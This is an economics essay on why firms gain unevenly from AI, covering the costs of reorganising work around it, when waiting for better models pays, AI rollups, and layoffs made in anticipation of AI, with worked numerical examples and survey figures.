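*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models why the same AI can be worth a lot to one firm and nothing to another. In the model, a retailer decides what to recommend and what to stock. Without AI, it recommends its bestseller to everyone and stocks plenty of it. AI can identify the right product for each customer, but the stock manager doesn't automatically know what the AI will recommend.

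In a modular firm, each decision has value on its own. For example, some customers will buy a second-best product because it is available immediately. In a tightly linked firm, such as a service that posts clothes to subscribers, a sale happens only if the product is right and in stock. Suppose the bestseller suits half of customers. In the modular firm, a correct recommendation is worth $3 and having the recommended product in stock is worth $1. In the linked firm, getting both right is worth $6 and anything else is worth nothing.

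| Average value per customer | Modular firm | Tightly linked firm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| AI recommends, stock unchanged | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| AI recommends, stock manager knows what it will recommend | $4.00 | $6.00 |

AI used as a point solution adds $1 per customer at the modular firm and nothing at the linked one, because the linked firm recommends items it doesn't have in stock. Once the stock manager knows what the AI will recommend, the linked firm gains $3, twice as much as the modular firm. Agrawal and colleagues leave out the cost of that communication, which could mean new software, new meetings or a new manager in a real company. Early trials may therefore fail at the firms with the most to gain from AI.

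AI agents could reduce this problem. An agent that reads the same emails and uses the same software as an employee can take over a role without anyone redesigning the surrounding work. PYMNTS's *AI Transforms Work Faster Than Companies Can Reorganize* describes an agent at Microsoft that answers enquiries from small businesses, writes the sales emails, records what happened and books the revenue, with no person involved. An agent that kept its colleagues informed would also provide the communication that the linked retailer lacked.

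But selling to small businesses is fairly modular work. An executive at the data company Snowflake told the same conference that trials often succeed within one part of a business, but agents stall when they need information from several systems with different rules. Large companies have a lot of work that requires information from several such systems.

Goldfarb told the engineering body IET that a firm which puts AI into an existing workflow can usually expect, at best, "what you've always done, but a little bit better". That small gain may still satisfy an employer who wants a smaller wage bill. A firm that replaced ten clerks with agents costing nearly as much would produce the same output with ten fewer people. Cheap new products, which might create jobs elsewhere, are more likely to come from system solutions, which reorganise work around AI. Slow reorganisation could therefore delay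 the benefits of AI more than the job losses.

### Using AI to reorganise

AI might also raise *k* by doing some of the work of reorganising. Neil Ashe, chief executive of the lighting company Acuity, said at the conference PYMNTS covered that AI agents finished one of the company's engineering modernisation programmes in 30 days, when it would once have taken up to ten years. That would be about 120 times as fast, although "up to ten years" is presumably an estimate. But Acuity then had to redesign the rest of the workflow before it could benefit, and Ashe considers "the changing of the company part" harder than the technology.

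Suppose a redesign takes 24 months, with 10 for writing software and documenting processes and 14 for reaching agreement, training staff and filling new posts. If AI handled the software and documentation overnight, the redesign would still take 14 months, a saving of about 40%. In the model with steady growth in possible use, a firm that was two years behind would be 14 months behind. More capable AI would shorten the delay further only if it also sped up agreement, training or filling posts.

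AI may itself speed up some parts of reorganisation. The startups in the INSEAD experiment found more uses for AI after a few hours of case studies, and a chatbot could presumably offer something similar to any manager. Staff might also learn a new process faster with an assistant that answered their questions. But neither would settle a dispute between two departments over which one loses staff.

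### Starting new firms or rebuilding old ones

A market can reorganise faster than its established firms if customers move to new firms, and AI-native startups already employ fewer people than their rivals. But new firms start small. If AI-native firms had 2% of a market and grew by 50% a year while the market stayed the same size, they would take about eight years to reach half of it, or a little under five if they doubled every year.

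Investors may have found a faster way to reorganise firms. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI rollups", in which venture capital or private equity firms buy ordinary businesses, such as accounting firms and dental practices, and put engineers inside them to rebuild the work around AI. The buyer immediately gets clients, licences and a reputation that a startup would need years to earn. But it also gets the old routines, and American factories with long-established routines lost the most when they adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to tell whether rollups are more than hype.

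### When it pays to wait

A firm that reorganises slowly may be making a sensible choice, because a redesign built for today's models may be out of date before it has paid for itself. Suppose a firm planning over three years can spend $1 million on a redesign that saves $600,000 a year with today's models. Models released a year from now will save $1.2 million a year, but only if the firm designs its work around them.

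| Plan | Savings | Cost of redesign | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign now and keep it | $1.8 million | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| Wait a year, then redesign | $2.4 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Redesign now and start again after a year | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Redesign now and adapt it after a year for $300,000 | $3 million | $1.3 million | $1.7 million |

The firm should redesign now if adapting that redesign later would cost less than the $600,000 it would save in the first year. Waiting is better if the second redesign would cost more, as it would if the firm had to start again from scratch.

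The effort of adapting a redesign therefore matters, and AI may be reducing it. Garicano told Mounk that a study of 46,000 European Parliament speeches on climate policy took six months. He repeated the analysis for speeches about AI in six to ten hours by giving Claude Code, an AI coding tool, the files from the original study. Research code is easier to copy than a department, but some parts of a redesign should also be reusable. Clean data, written instructions and tests of output are useful whichever model a firm uses, though rules about which cases go to a person will probably need rewriting with every new model.

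Firms also have less reason to wait as the savings grow. A year later, the firm in the example could save $1.2 million a year, more than a complete redesign costs, so it should go ahead even if it expected to start again 12 months later. As more firms reach this point, a period of waiting could end with many of them redesigning at about the same time.

AT&T's history partly fits this pattern, since its small exchanges had little reason to automate until the switches improved or their towns grew. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, describes a similar delay with tractors, which reached America's Wheat Belt in the late 1910s and took another two decades to spread through the Corn Belt. Rinehart uses this to argue that firms' readiness to reorganise now limits AI. But by Rinehart's own account, the early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs, and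 Corn Belt farmers adopted tractors after manufacturers had built a versatile, affordable one, so they may have been waiting for a better machine.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is waiting for better models, has given up on AI or never tried it. PYMNTS found that only 26.7% of finance chiefs planned to increase their budgets for generative AI over the following 12 months, down from 53.3% a year earlier. Half of the firms with very positive returns planned to spend more, compared with 16.7% of those with negligible returns. Firms that didn't plan to spend more therefore seem more likely to be disappointed than waiting, though a firm waiting for better models would also report no plans to increase its budget.

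### Cutting jobs before AI can do the work

In the model, firms never use more AI than is possible, so the labour market can only lag behind the technology. But employers can cut jobs before the technology is ready, by dismissing people they expect AI to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says nine in ten companies preparing such layoffs have no tested AI system ready to take over the work.

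Dismissing staff before testing the AI is risky. Suppose a company wants to replace 40 support staff who each earn $50,000 a year, and could test the AI for six months first. If the AI works, dismissing them immediately saves an extra $1 million in wages. If it doesn't, leaving customers unanswered costs the company at least as much as it saves in wages, and it also spends perhaps $25,000 a person, or $1 million in total, on severance, recruitment and training to rebuild the team. Dismissing staff early therefore makes sense only if the AI is more likely than not to work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the dismissed staff take with them the knowledge that people need to use AI well.

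A company can often avoid the gamble by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of staff leave each year, a team shrinks by nearly 40% in three years without any dismissals. This would produce the pattern in the American payroll data, where young people's employment fell in exposed occupations mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

Companies that cut staff too soon may have to hire again, but how often this happens is unclear. Garicano told Mounk that some customer service workers who lose their jobs are rehired for different ones, and that American labour statistics show little overall change. This could mean that firms are correcting mistakes or reorganising untidily.

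Some of these cuts probably had little to do with AI. In a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of American hiring managers admitted they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. The payments company Block, which blamed its large cuts on AI, had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic. One of its data scientists reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI tools.

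Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers have reasons to leave the box empty and to mention AI to investors, so the true share of layoffs involving AI probably lies between what they report to the state and what they tell investors.
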